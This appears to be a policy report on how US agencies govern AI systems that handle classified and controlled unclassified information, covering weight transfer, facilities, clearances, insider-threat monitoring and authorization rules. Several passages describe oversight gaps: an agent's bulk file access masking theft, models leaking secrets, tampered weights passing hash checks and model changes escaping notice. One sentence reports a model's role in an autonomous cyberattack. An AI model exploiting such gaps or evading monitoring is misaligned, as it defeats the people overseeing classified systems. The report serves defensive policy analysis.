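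When a file moves from a more classified network to a less classified one, the main danger is disclosure. The system checks classification labels, searches for forbidden words and removes hidden data, and a person may review the file before release. Software can check a table of aircraft positions fairly well because every field has a fixed format, but it has much more trouble with an AI-written paragraph, which could reveal a secret in any wording.

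Labels would help, but MITRE found that many cross-domain solutions remove them by default, and analysts then have to mark the material again by hand. Even if an AI system labeled every sentence of a summary correctly, those labels might be removed when the summary moves to another network.

An office at NSA sets the technical standards for cross-domain solutions. Its "Raise the Bar" strategy covers every such solution that protects U.S. classified information, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The office got its national role from a 2022 presidential memorandum, according to training slides from CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information center. The Defense Department's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) ties approval of each connection to the general process for authorizing systems. The Army sends all its cloud cross-domain requirements to a single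 committee, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy*.

Approval times vary even for the same design. One company told MITRE that it waited months for approval of a cross-domain solution it had copied from another program, where it had been approved in weeks.

### Moving a new model version to a Secret network

Suppose a company releases a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, so the files take up about a terabyte. The company trained it without any government data. Under the existing rules, it could reach a Secret network like this:

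1. The company computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes.
2. It delivers the files to an unclassified government system. Staff there check the signature, scan the software that runs the model, and test the model on unclassified tasks.
3. The files cross to the Secret network through an approved cross-domain solution or on a drive.
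4. Staff on the Secret side compute the hashes again, compare them with the company's list, and test the model on Secret material. The officials responsible for the system approve the change.
5. The model goes into service on servers in a vault or open storage area. If a drive carried it across, the drive normally stays on the Secret side.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Defense Department's networks, already moves other software this way. Mohseni (2025) reported in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that DISA won approval to send software from unclassified to classified systems through a cloud service. Until then, staff often had to burn CDs by hand, and a one-terabyte model would fill more than 1,400 of them.

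The inspection in step 3 suits ordinary software better than weights. A cross-domain solution can confirm that a file contains only numbers and that nobody has altered it since the company signed it, but it cannot determine from those numbers how the model will behave. Rebuilding the file with different numbers would also change the model.

One approved connection can carry many versions, but staff have to test each one. If testing takes two months and the company releases a version every two months, users on the Secret network will always be a version behind. Fixing faults is slow too. An error log from the Secret network may contain Secret prompts, so the company's uncleared engineers cannot read it. Either someone has to write an unclassified description of the fault, or a cleared engineer has to work on it in an approved room.

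If an agency trains the model further on Secret documents and the new weights are Secret, a drive that holds them needs two layers of tamper-evident wrapping to travel between sites. Part 2001 would still let the agency send the drive by registered mail. Top Secret weights could not be mailed and would have to go by cleared courier or over an approved network.

### Power, cooling and shared chips

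An Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 100 American homes, and turns nearly all of it into heat. The rack needs liquid cooling, and the pipes need openings to leave the room. The SCIF specification, however, calls for few openings and a single entry point for electricity. Data centers often have two separate power feeds so that one failure doesn't stop the machines. The single entry point is a "should" in the specification, so the accrediting official has some discretion to allow a second.

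Separate networks also prevent the sharing that makes commercial data centers efficient. A cloud company can move work to whichever chips are idle, but an agency cannot simply lend idle chips on its Secret network to unclassified users. Suppose an office needs up to 100 chips at each of three security levels, but never more than 150 in total at once. With separate clusters, it has to buy 300 chips, whereas 150 would be enough if all three levels could share them.

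Repairs raise a similar problem. The drives in an AI server keep their data without power, unlike the main memory on its AI chips, so an agency cannot just send a broken server back to the manufacturer. The agency must destroy any drives it discards so thoroughly that nobody could reconstruct the information.

### Models at the tactical edge

Military units want to run models at the tactical edge, meaning on ships, aircraft and vehicles, and on laptops near the fighting. A patrol can't count on guards arriving within 15 minutes. The SCIF specification has a chapter on temporary, airborne and shipboard facilities. Under Part 2001, agency heads may adopt alternative protections when operations require them.

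An enemy who captures the equipment may get the whole model. Encryption protects the weights while the machine is off, but a running model usually holds them unencrypted in memory. A unit carrying a general model and only the documents for its mission would lose less than one carrying a model trained on a large classified archive.

Space and power are scarce at the edge, so using one computer for several classification levels is appealing. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) describes the Air Force's interest in multi-level security, in which information at different levels shares one system and each user sees only what their clearance allows. Collins also quotes a contractor who warns that a retrieval program could fetch a document above the user's clearance. The contractor recommends one index that filters documents by attributes such as classification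 level.

That filter has to work before any passage reaches the model, since models can't be relied on to keep what they have been given out of their answers. It also depends on accurate labels, which documents may have lost when they crossed from another network. Filtering documents doesn't stop a model from revealing secrets it memorized in training.

### Training in ordinary buildings

Under the SCIF specification, U.S. companies employing U.S. citizens should build the room, and the accrediting official must approve a security plan before the contract is awarded. At many overseas sites, technicians with Top Secret clearances watch uncleared workers to make sure they don't hide listening devices in the structure.

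No comparable rule covers how a company builds a commercial model that will run in that room. Weights that the company trains on its own data are not controlled information, so Part 2001 and SP 800-171 do not apply to its data center or the people who work there. If an intruder altered the weights before the company signed them, the agency would install the altered model, and hash checks would not detect the change.

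The research institute RAND has proposed security levels for protecting model weights at AI companies, but they are voluntary. Even if the Defense Department has these companies train models on classified data in accredited data centers, they would probably start with weights they had already trained in ordinary data centers. The department would have to secure that earlier training through its contracts or test for tampering afterward.

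## Personnel security: clearances, need-to-know and insider threats

Walls and separated networks do not protect against people who are allowed inside, so the government vets those people before giving them access and monitors them afterward. Both practices date from a time when only people could read a file and decide what to do with it.

### The three conditions for access

Executive Order 13526 sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must have decided that the person is eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. The person must also have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information. *Executive Order 12968, Access to Classified Information*, from 1995, sets the same conditions for employees and requires an investigation first.

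The nondisclosure agreement is a contract that normally binds the signer for life. The government can fire or prosecute someone who breaks it, and can also sue to stop a disclosure or to claim the profits from a book that reveals secrets.

Need-to-know depends on the particular information. Suppose two analysts have Secret clearances, and one studies North Korean missiles while the other studies shipping in the Baltic. Neither may read the other's reports out of curiosity. In practice, the person who holds a document often decides whether a colleague needs it.

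Agencies can waive need-to-know for historians and some former officials. In an emergency that threatens lives, an agency head can disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for access.

### Investigation, adjudication and continuous vetting

The Director of National Intelligence sets vetting policy for the executive branch. An applicant fills in a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. For a Secret clearance, investigators mostly check records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbors and former managers.

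A trained official called an adjudicator then applies the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). Three concern loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. The others cover sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

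Adjudicators judge a person's life as a whole rather than adding up a score. They weigh the good and the bad, including how serious any misconduct was, how long ago it happened and whether it exposes the person to blackmail. An applicant with large medical debts and a repayment plan might pass, while one who hid smaller gambling debts might not. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. They have "no positive test for allegiance", in ODNI's words, so they look for signs of disloyalty.

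Until recently, investigators typically reinvestigated Top Secret holders every five years and Secret holders every ten. Continuous vetting replaces those periodic reviews with automated checks of criminal, terrorism, financial and public records. If police arrest an analyst for drunk driving, the security office may get an alert within days. Staff confirm that the record belongs to the right person, and an adjudicator may review the case under the same 13 guidelines. Clearance holders must also report certain events themselves, including foreign travel and close foreign contacts.

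### The looser test for CUI

People don't need a clearance to access CUI. Under 32 CFR Part 2002, agencies should share it when doing so furthers a "lawful government purpose", unless a law or a marking forbids it. Such a purpose is any activity that the government authorizes or recognizes as within its legal authority. A marking can, for example, limit a document to federal employees or exclude foreigners. SP 800-171 requires contractors to screen people before letting them use systems that hold CUI, but it doesn't specify how.

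An AI agent fits the "lawful government purpose" test for CUI more easily than it fits the three conditions for classified information, because the CUI test is mainly about why the information is shared. An agent that sorts CUI drawings for a Navy repair contract serves such a purpose. But the regulation describes the "authorized holder" of CUI as an individual, an organization or a group of users, so a person or organization has to answer for what the agent does.

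### Insider threat programs

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with a clearance, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of government documents. Executive Order 13587 followed in 2011 and requires every agency that operates or uses a classified computer network to run an insider threat program, which looks for people who might misuse their access, deliberately or by accident. Contractors with clearances must run one too, under a senior official they appoint. A company that handles only CUI has a lighter duty under SP 800-171, which is to train its staff to recognize and report warning signs.

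Agencies monitor what each user does on classified networks. The Committee on National Security Systems calls for tools that can record keystrokes, capture screens, read email and chat, and follow a file after someone renames or moves it. Insider threat program staff combine the monitoring data with personnel and security records.

Each program sets its own threshold for opening an inquiry because there is no single national one. Typical triggers include large downloads at odd hours, searches unrelated to a person's job, repeated attempts to open blocked files, unexplained wealth and unreported foreign travel. Many inquiries end with an innocent explanation. If the evidence suggests that someone has passed classified information to a foreign power, the agency must tell the FBI immediately.

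AI agents make insider-threat triggers less reliable. An analyst who opens 5,000 files overnight looks suspicious, but an agent working for that analyst might do so every night. If monitoring staff set their software to ignore the agent, the analyst could use it as cover for stealing files. If they don't, they could face a false alarm every morning. Giving the agent its own technical identity would help staff distinguish its activity from the analyst's, but they would still need to know what normal behavior looks like for an agent whose tasks change daily.

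### The people around an AI system

Executive Order 13526 defines access as the "ability or opportunity" to gain knowledge of classified information. A cloud administrator who can open Secret files therefore needs a clearance, even if the job never involves reading them. The same applies to a developer who can query or copy a model whose weights are Secret.

Data labelers tag images or rate a model's answers so that developers can train on the results. Commercial AI companies often give this work to large numbers of temporary workers abroad, which is impossible with classified images. Even with cleared labelers, need-to-know is hard to apply, because a random sample of images might come from dozens of unrelated programs. An agency could take the time to sort the images by program first, or it could decide that the job creates a need to know everything in the sample, which might give a temporary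 worker broader access than most analysts have.

Only U.S. citizens can hold a security clearance. This is a bigger obstacle for AI companies, which hire researchers from all over the world. An agency can give a noncitizen with rare expertise limited access for a specific project, but a company will usually have to keep its foreign researchers off classified work.

The company itself also needs an eligibility decision, and foreign investors can slow that down. Companies told MITRE that the government's review of foreign ownership, control or influence commonly takes 40 weeks or more.

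Clearance rules, like facility rules, don't cover the engineers who train a commercial model on the company's own data, so an agency might never learn who they were. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which calls for security requirements for AI systems, does include workforce provisions.

### The digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, as the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica revealed in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025). The systems held unclassified data, some of which directly supported military operations. The department required anyone with access to such data to be a U.S. citizen, national or permanent resident, so Microsoft paired the engineers with "digital escorts", U.S. citizens who had clearances.

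An engineer in China would file a ticket, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the government system.

The escorts had clearances but often lacked the skills to judge the commands. A staffing company advertised one escort job at $18 an hour, with a Secret clearance as the main requirement and specific technical skills as "nice to have". Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft staff in China. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the program told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea".

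Microsoft replied that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data, and that it trained the escorts and reviewed requests internally. A former vice president said audit logs and other safeguards left little risk. ProPublica didn't report any attack by an escorted engineer, but it would be hard to know whether one had happened.

The government had approved the arrangement without fully understanding it. Microsoft's 125-page security plan, submitted in February 2025, described escorts for "non-screened personnel" but omitted that some of those people were foreigners working abroad, ProPublica found from a copy. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviewed and accepted the plan. NIST's guidance on maintenance work already called for "technically qualified" escorts, so better enforcement might have caught the problem without a new rule.

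Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work in July 2025. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had hidden anything in the code, according to ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (2025). Hegseth had written that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" have access. But the department said escorted foreigners with "view-only" access might be an acceptable risk, depending on their country.

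*Pentagon Bans Tech Vendors From Using China-Based Personnel After ProPublica Investigation* (Dudley, 2025) reports that the Pentagon changed its cloud security rules in September. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, and escorts must be technically qualified in whatever they supervise. Companies must also log who escorted whom and which commands were run.

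Congress went further in December, requiring the department to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to its cloud systems, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025). The department had to brief Congress by June 2026 and must do so annually for three more years. The ban applies even when a U.S. citizen escort supervises the work, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025).

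Published summaries disagree about whom the law covers. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries, while GovWin describes a ban on citizens of those countries. The second ban would cover a Chinese citizen with U.S. permanent residence who works for an AI company in California, but the first would not. Any company with such staff should check the statute.

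### No category for software that reads and decides

An AI agent that maintained the same cloud systems would be in much the same position as the engineer in China, writing commands that a less expert person with a clearance approves. But the ban would not apply to the agent. A House version of the ban, *Prohibition on Access to Department of Defense Cloud-Based Resources* (Stefanik, 2025), covered direct and indirect access, with or without supervision by a U.S. citizen, but only for individuals who were citizens of a "foreign country of concern".

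The clearance rules don't cover the agent either. All three conditions in Executive Order 13526 apply to "a person". Directive 4 covers a person who "performs work for or on behalf of the executive branch". An agent performs such work but is not a person, and most of what an adjudicator examines has only a rough equivalent for software:

| What the rules rely on | For an employee | Closest equivalent for an AI agent |
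|---|---|---|
| History | Records and interviews covering years | Test results for one version of the model |
| Loyalty and foreign ties | Relatives, contacts, travel, property | The developer's owners and staff, and the training data |
| Finances | Debts and unexplained wealth | None |
| Honesty | Lying on the questionnaire is a crime | Tests for deception |
| A signed promise | Nondisclosure agreement | The developer's contract |
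| Punishment | Dismissal, lawsuits, prison | Someone can switch it off |

The agent may also read far more than any employee. An analyst reading 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in eight hours, while software feeding a model 2,000 words a second would cover that in one minute. No clearance rule requires anyone to judge the agent's discretion, although an official must formally judge the analyst's before the analyst opens any files.

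MITRE found that contractors' security problems rarely came from gaps in law or basic policy. But it was studying delays and costs in a program from 1993, so the finding may not apply to software that chooses which files to open.

### Treating the agent as equipment

One answer is that agencies have always vetted software as equipment. Executive Order 13526 treats computers separately from people and requires agencies to ensure that their systems prevent unauthorized people from accessing information and protect its integrity. A search engine on a Secret network reads every file to build its index without holding a clearance. Agencies can also vet the maker. Congress restricted the Defense Department's use of AI from companies under certain foreign influence, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

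This works well against theft, tampering and untrustworthy suppliers. Equipment testing has an advantage over a background investigation, because an agency can run the same model through 10,000 trial tasks before giving it real secrets, which it can't do with a job applicant. A clearance would add little, since it relies on a signature and the threat of prison to influence a person who understands them.

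An agent is less like a search engine when it makes choices. A search engine applies the same rule to every file and sends nothing on its own, and testers can check it against its specification. An agent that decides which reports matter and who should receive the briefing exercises the kind of discretion that adjudicators try to assess in people, and "prepare a useful briefing and send it to the right people" is too vague to serve as a specification. Directive 4 also warns that "no amount of oversight or security procedures" can replace the integrity of the person entrusted with secrets, but with an agent, an agency can rely only on oversight, procedures and test results.

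### Holding the user responsible

The other answer is that the user remains responsible. An employee who tells an agent to summarize five reports, reads the summary and sends it to a colleague is responsible for that disclosure, just as if the employee had written the summary. The existing rules are enough for work like this. Executive Order 13526 provides for sanctions against people who negligently disclose classified information, so blaming the software is a poor excuse.

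They are much weaker when the user doesn't see the agent's choices or can't judge them. The escorts were responsible for every command they pasted, but that didn't help them recognize a bad one. The former Microsoft engineer said that an escort's presence "just allows for there to be a recording and a witness". An employee who approves 300 agent actions a day may be no better at catching a bad one, even with the right expertise.

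Some agents have no user when they act, because a schedule or another agent starts them. If such an agent sends a Secret summary to the wrong list, investigators could examine the actions of the person who set it up, the administrator who gave it access or the official who approved the system, but each might have acted reasonably. The main criminal laws on disclosure generally require intent, knowledge or gross negligence, so perhaps nobody would be liable.

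The Defense Department could borrow its new rule for escorts and require anyone who approves an agent's actions to be technically qualified in the work. Qualified people would be hard to find. In November 2026, a department official said its cyber workforce of about 240,000 was 24,000 people short (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). The department is making AI training mandatory for that workforce, but many users of agents on classified networks will be intelligence analysts, planners and logistics staff.

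## How a government AI system is authorized to run

An agency may not run a computer system until a senior official signs an authorization to operate, even if the staff are cleared and the room is approved. By signing, the official accepts the risks that remain despite the system's safeguards. The authorization covers one system as described, which works well for a payroll database but less well for a model that its supplier replaces every few months.

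### One assistant from start to finish

NIST describes the standard procedure, the Risk Management Framework, in its guide SP 800-37. Suppose a civilian agency that inspects dams wants an assistant to answer its engineers' questions. A search program retrieves passages from old inspection reports, some of which describe structural weaknesses and are CUI. A commercial model in a cloud service then writes the answer.

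The agency starts by rating the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It rates confidentiality moderate, the minimum for CUI Basic, and availability low, because engineers can open the reports themselves. Integrity is harder to rate. If an answer describes a growing crack as stable, engineers might put off an urgent repair. The agency settles on moderate because its engineers must check each answer against the report. That rating is right only while they keep checking, and people tend to stop checking a tool that is usually correct.

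Next, the agency selects a baseline, the starting set of controls for a system of that sensitivity. SP 800-53 contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families, such as access control, incident response and supply chain risk management. A companion document, SP 800-53B, assigns roughly 150 of them to low-impact systems, 290 to moderate and 370 to high. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline, so the dam assistant gets the moderate one. If the agency had rated integrity high, the system would have needed about 80 more controls. Some of these, such as stricter rules on backup sites, would not address wrong answers.

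Some controls in the moderate baseline suit the assistant better than others:

| Control | Family | What it requires | For the dam assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Access control | Allow only access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks" | The search program can open inspection reports but not personnel files |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | System and information integrity | "Check the validity of" inputs that the agency lists | Easy for a dam's ID number, hard for a question in plain English |
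| CM-4, Impact Analyses | Configuration management | Analyze the security effects of changes "prior to change implementation" | The agency studies a new model version before engineers use it |

The agency then tailors the baseline by dropping controls that don't apply, adding others, and filling in details that NIST leaves open, such as how long to keep logs. An overlay contains some of these decisions, made in advance for a whole type of system. NIST has been writing overlays for AI, and the Defense Department's tailoring guide has a similar purpose.

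The agency relies heavily on the cloud company to implement the controls, because the company already has guards, locks and backup power. The agency "inherits" those controls and records in a security plan who is responsible for each control. Assessors who did not build the assistant read the documents, interview staff and run tests. They might check that an engineer can't use the assistant to reach a report the engineer isn't allowed to open. But no control in the moderate baseline limits how often the assistant may misstate a report, although that is the harm the agency worried about when it rated integrity.

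The authorizing official receives the plan, the assessors' findings and a list of unfixed weaknesses with deadlines. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. An approval commonly lasts up to three years, during which staff scan for new flaws and review changes.

### How national security systems differ

Suppose military engineers want a similar assistant for Secret reports. Their system is a national security system, so they choose controls using Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSI 1253). The controls still come from SP 800-53, but the three properties keep separate ratings, each with three levels, which allows 27 combinations. The engineers could rate integrity high and apply the strictest integrity controls without also applying the strictest rules for backup sites. They then add an overlay for classified information. The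 Defense Department also uses CNSSI 1253 for its unclassified systems.

Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, which ODNI issued in 2008. The directive moved them from their own accreditation process to the standards of NIST and the Committee on National Security Systems, and encouraged them to reuse one another's assessments. An authorization under the directive covers the system, but the room that houses it needs separate accreditation as a SCIF.

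### What NSPM-12 changed

NSPM-12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), changed who writes and enforces the rules for those systems. President Trump signed it on June 12, 2026. Under the memorandum, the committee that adapts NIST's standards for classified systems has four members and a chair from the National Security Council staff. Other officials may only recommend advisers. They include the Attorney General, the CIA director, and the Secretary of Commerce, so NIST's parent department is not a member of the committee.

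Agencies must comply with the committee's directives. Because NIST's standards are the default minimum, a new NIST standard for AI systems would automatically apply to Secret and Top Secret networks unless the committee decided otherwise.

The memorandum also shifts authority between the committee and NSA. The NSA director may still issue emergency directives about serious threats, but the committee decides which of NSA's standing orders to keep and converts those into its own directives. The White House budget office oversees civilian agencies' national security systems, except those of intelligence agencies. Every agency must list its national security systems and update the list each year.

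The White House gave the committee 90 days to review all its policies and another 90 to rescind or harmonize the ones it identified. If the review took the full time, the second deadline falls on December 9, 2026. CNSSI 1253 is among the documents under review, so a team starting an AI project now should check which version applies. The memorandum contains no security requirement specific to AI, and mentions AI only when it refers to NSPM-11, a separate memorandum on AI from the same month.

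### Impact levels for cloud services

Most agencies rent AI models through the cloud. FedRAMP exists so that each agency doesn't have to assess the same service from scratch, but its approval doesn't replace the agency's own. At the Defense Department, a subscription service must have a FedRAMP authorization, comply with the department's cloud security guide, and receive an authorization to operate from a department official. The Defense Information Systems Agency issues provisional authorizations for cloud services, which department officials can use as a basis for their own.

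The department sorts cloud services by impact level, according to the information they may hold:

| Impact level | Information | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that is not CUI | Few beyond FedRAMP |
| 4 | CUI | Extra Defense Department controls |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI, and unclassified national security systems | Separation from customers outside the federal government |
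| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Classified facilities and networks, and cleared staff |

Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist. Officials also use the term "Level 7" for networks above Secret, but Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as only semi-official.

Cloud impact levels define what data a cloud service is permitted to handle. They are separate from the low, moderate and high ratings in FIPS 199, though both use the word "impact".

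### FedRAMP's faster track for AI

FedRAMP used to rely on long written descriptions of each service's controls, and a company usually needed an agency sponsor. In 2025, the program began testing a faster process called 20x, which companies can enter without a sponsor. It measures results through "Key Security Indicators", many of which software can check automatically.

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began prioritizing chatbots meant for federal workers' everyday use. To qualify, a company had to keep customers' data separate, offer business features such as role-based access, sell through the government's main purchasing schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also had to show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. These criteria determined only which services went first.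 None concerned how reliably a model answers or whether someone could manipulate it.

The track was fast by government standards but slower than planned. ChatGPT Enterprise, the first service on the priority list, was due to finish in early November 2025. The General Services Administration runs FedRAMP, and at the end of December its *AI in Action* (2025) was still forecasting the first three AI authorizations for January 2026.

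New rules in June 2026 replaced the old low, moderate and high levels with four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old levels in that order. The search company Perplexity won the first full Class C certification under the new rules (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). At the start of November, ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot phase and Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B one. No service had a full 20x certification at Class B or D. Nearly 100 products had started the process, including some from Anthropic.

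Because CUI Basic requires moderate confidentiality, Class C is the lowest class that clearly suits it. Staff cannot reliably tell from a product's name what information they may enter. Gemini for Government's pilot certification was comparable to the old low level, yet the Defense Department had cleared Gemini for sensitive unclassified work through its own process. Staff need to know which version they are using and which approval covers it.

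Companies can keep authorizations under the older process, Rev5, for now. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects these authorizations to end by the close of 2028 (*Time for a Change*, 2026).

### The Defense Department's replacement for the framework

In its instruction *DoDI 8510.01* (2014), the Defense Department adopted the Risk Management Framework and told its organizations to reuse one another's authorization documents. By 2025, officials were promising to "blow up" the framework. That September, the department, which had just begun to also call itself the Department of War, announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, and it emphasizes automation and constant monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*.

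The old process was not replaced as completely as the announcement suggested. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a software instruction issued a year later, still requires officials to issue and maintain authorizations to operate, and evidence produced under it is still used to assess security controls. The main difference is that software should produce much of that evidence continuously, so that assessors no longer have to gather most of it every few years.

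The instruction also pushes officials harder to reuse evidence. They "will accept" standard machine-readable evidence from approved software platforms to avoid repeating assessments, which should help with the delays that companies described to MITRE. For AI systems, some evidence is easier to reuse than other evidence. A second office can rely on proof that a server has the latest patches, but a test of how well a model summarizes travel rules is weak evidence of how well it reads aircraft maintenance logs.

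### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 for unclassified work, with only Gemini for Government available. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors were eligible to use it. Officials said that other models would soon follow, but the next two, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, did not arrive until August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5.

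In June, OpenAI expected its model to arrive on GenAI.mil in early July, as Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. The delay was partly due to security testing, which took months, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Demand was already high, with almost 1.7 million people using GenAI.mil by July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

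It is less clear what those users can do with agents. In May, the department said they had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said in September, "I can't build agents," and who also couldn't connect other software to GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox. The two accounts may mean different things by "agent". The department might count a saved set of instructions for filling in travel forms, which can't send email. The difference matters to an authorizing official because an agent that can send email can send CUI to the wrong person.

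The portal is also still changing. ChatGPT's military version started with chat, files, projects and customizable assistants, and the department said it would add features over time. With each addition, the original approval may no longer accurately describe the product.

### Models on Secret and Top Secret networks

Much less is public about classified networks. On May 1, 2026, the Department of War announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies had agreed to deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. They are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The announcement gives no model versions, test results or authorization dates. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing contracts. An agreement to deploy a model is different from an authorization to run a particular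 system that uses it.

Some of these models were in use by September. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that users of Maven, a military data and targeting system built by Palantir, had tried and liked newer versions of ChatGPT. He said users found Grok faster. These comments don't show how the models performed in security assessments.

The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) questioned in a July letter how little the department had told Congress and the public about its use of these tools. The department has good reason to keep some details secret, because a list of a model's known weaknesses would help an adversary. It could still publish the kinds of tests a model must pass before it reaches a Secret network, while withholding the results.

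### When the approved system changes

An authorization package describes hardware, software versions, connections and controls. If someone adds a server to the dam assistant, the description is visibly out of date. A model's behavior can change while almost everything in the description stays the same:

- The cloud company replaces the model with a newer version at the same network address, and the new one is more willing to guess when the reports are unclear.
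- An administrator adds "keep answers short" to the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, and the model starts leaving out warnings about old data.
- A developer connects an email tool, and a system that could only write answers can now send CUI out of the agency.

The last change is the easiest to recognize as a security matter because it adds a connection. The other two could harm the dam engineers just as much, because the engineers might act on a bad answer.

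Cloud companies used to need the government's permission to make significant changes to an authorized service. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that companies could notify agencies instead. FedRAMP argued that the old process had encouraged companies to build separate government versions of their products and had delayed agencies' access to improvements. Such delays are a serious problem with AI because new versions come out so often.

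The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes by type. If the cloud company made the changes, they would probably fall like this:

| Change to the service | Type | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patches and performance tuning | Routine recurring | None |
| A new model in an approved AI service, with no federal data going to new services | Adaptive | Within 10 business days after the change |
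| A new AI feature that uses federal data differently, such as training on it | Transformative | Initial plans 30 business days before, final plans 10 business days before, and further notices afterward |
| A move to another certification class | Class change | Requires a new assessment |

The first three rows all describe significant changes. The email tool would probably be transformative, because it uses federal data in a new way. The edit to the standing instructions is harder to classify. A company might treat it as routine tuning, and then no agency would hear about it. If the agency's own staff made the edit, FedRAMP's notice rules wouldn't apply, and the agency would have to rely on its own CM-4 analysis. In October, FedRAMP also linked CM-4 to a company's duty to evaluate changes.

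For AI, these rules depend mainly on where federal data goes and what the service does with it, and much less on whether the model behaves differently. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had its FedRAMP authorization, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). Weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. Under the new rules, a company could add a model like that as an adaptive change and tell agencies up to two weeks later, provided federal data didn't go anywhere new.

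Companies must also give agencies quarterly reports that list transformative changes, accepted vulnerabilities and security incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The law firm's list does not include adaptive changes, such as a new model.

An agency can protect itself by testing the model regularly. The dam agency might keep 500 questions with known answers and rerun them every night. If the usual error rate is 2%, it should expect about 10 wrong answers. A new version with a 5% error rate would produce about 25, far more than chance would explain. With only 50 questions, the same change would raise the expected number from 1 to 2.5, and the agency could easily miss it. The agency could also ask the company to keep the old version available until the tests are finished, though the contract would have to provide for that.

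### Continuous authorization and AI-assisted software

The Defense Department faced a version of this problem long before chatbots, because modern software teams may release updates every day. Many defense agencies called authorization the longest step in developing and deploying software, according to MeriTalk. In 2022, the department's senior information security officer issued a memorandum on continuous authorization to operate. FedTech's *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025) contrasts this approach with the earlier reliance on temporary authorizations.

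Under continuous authorization, the official approves a team's way of building and monitoring software instead of each release. The team must monitor its controls constantly, defend the system actively against attacks and secure its software supply chain. If an update fails an automated security test, the team doesn't release it. If monitoring shows that the team has lost control of its risks, the official can withdraw the approval.

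Continuous authorization suits ordinary software because many software faults are easy to define, such as a component with a known flaw, which a scanner can detect. Because scanners can't determine whether a new model will judge a cracked dam the same way the old one did, a team could release a new model every week under continuous authorization and pass every security scan while the models' answers got worse.

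The Department of War's September 2026 instruction partly closes that gap. For each "AI-enabled capability", organizations must identify the risks of the particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them while the system runs. These requirements are closer to what the dam agency needs than anything in the moderate baseline. But the instruction sets no minimum score and doesn't require a new authorization when performance falls. An official who wants either protection has to write it into the conditions of the approval.

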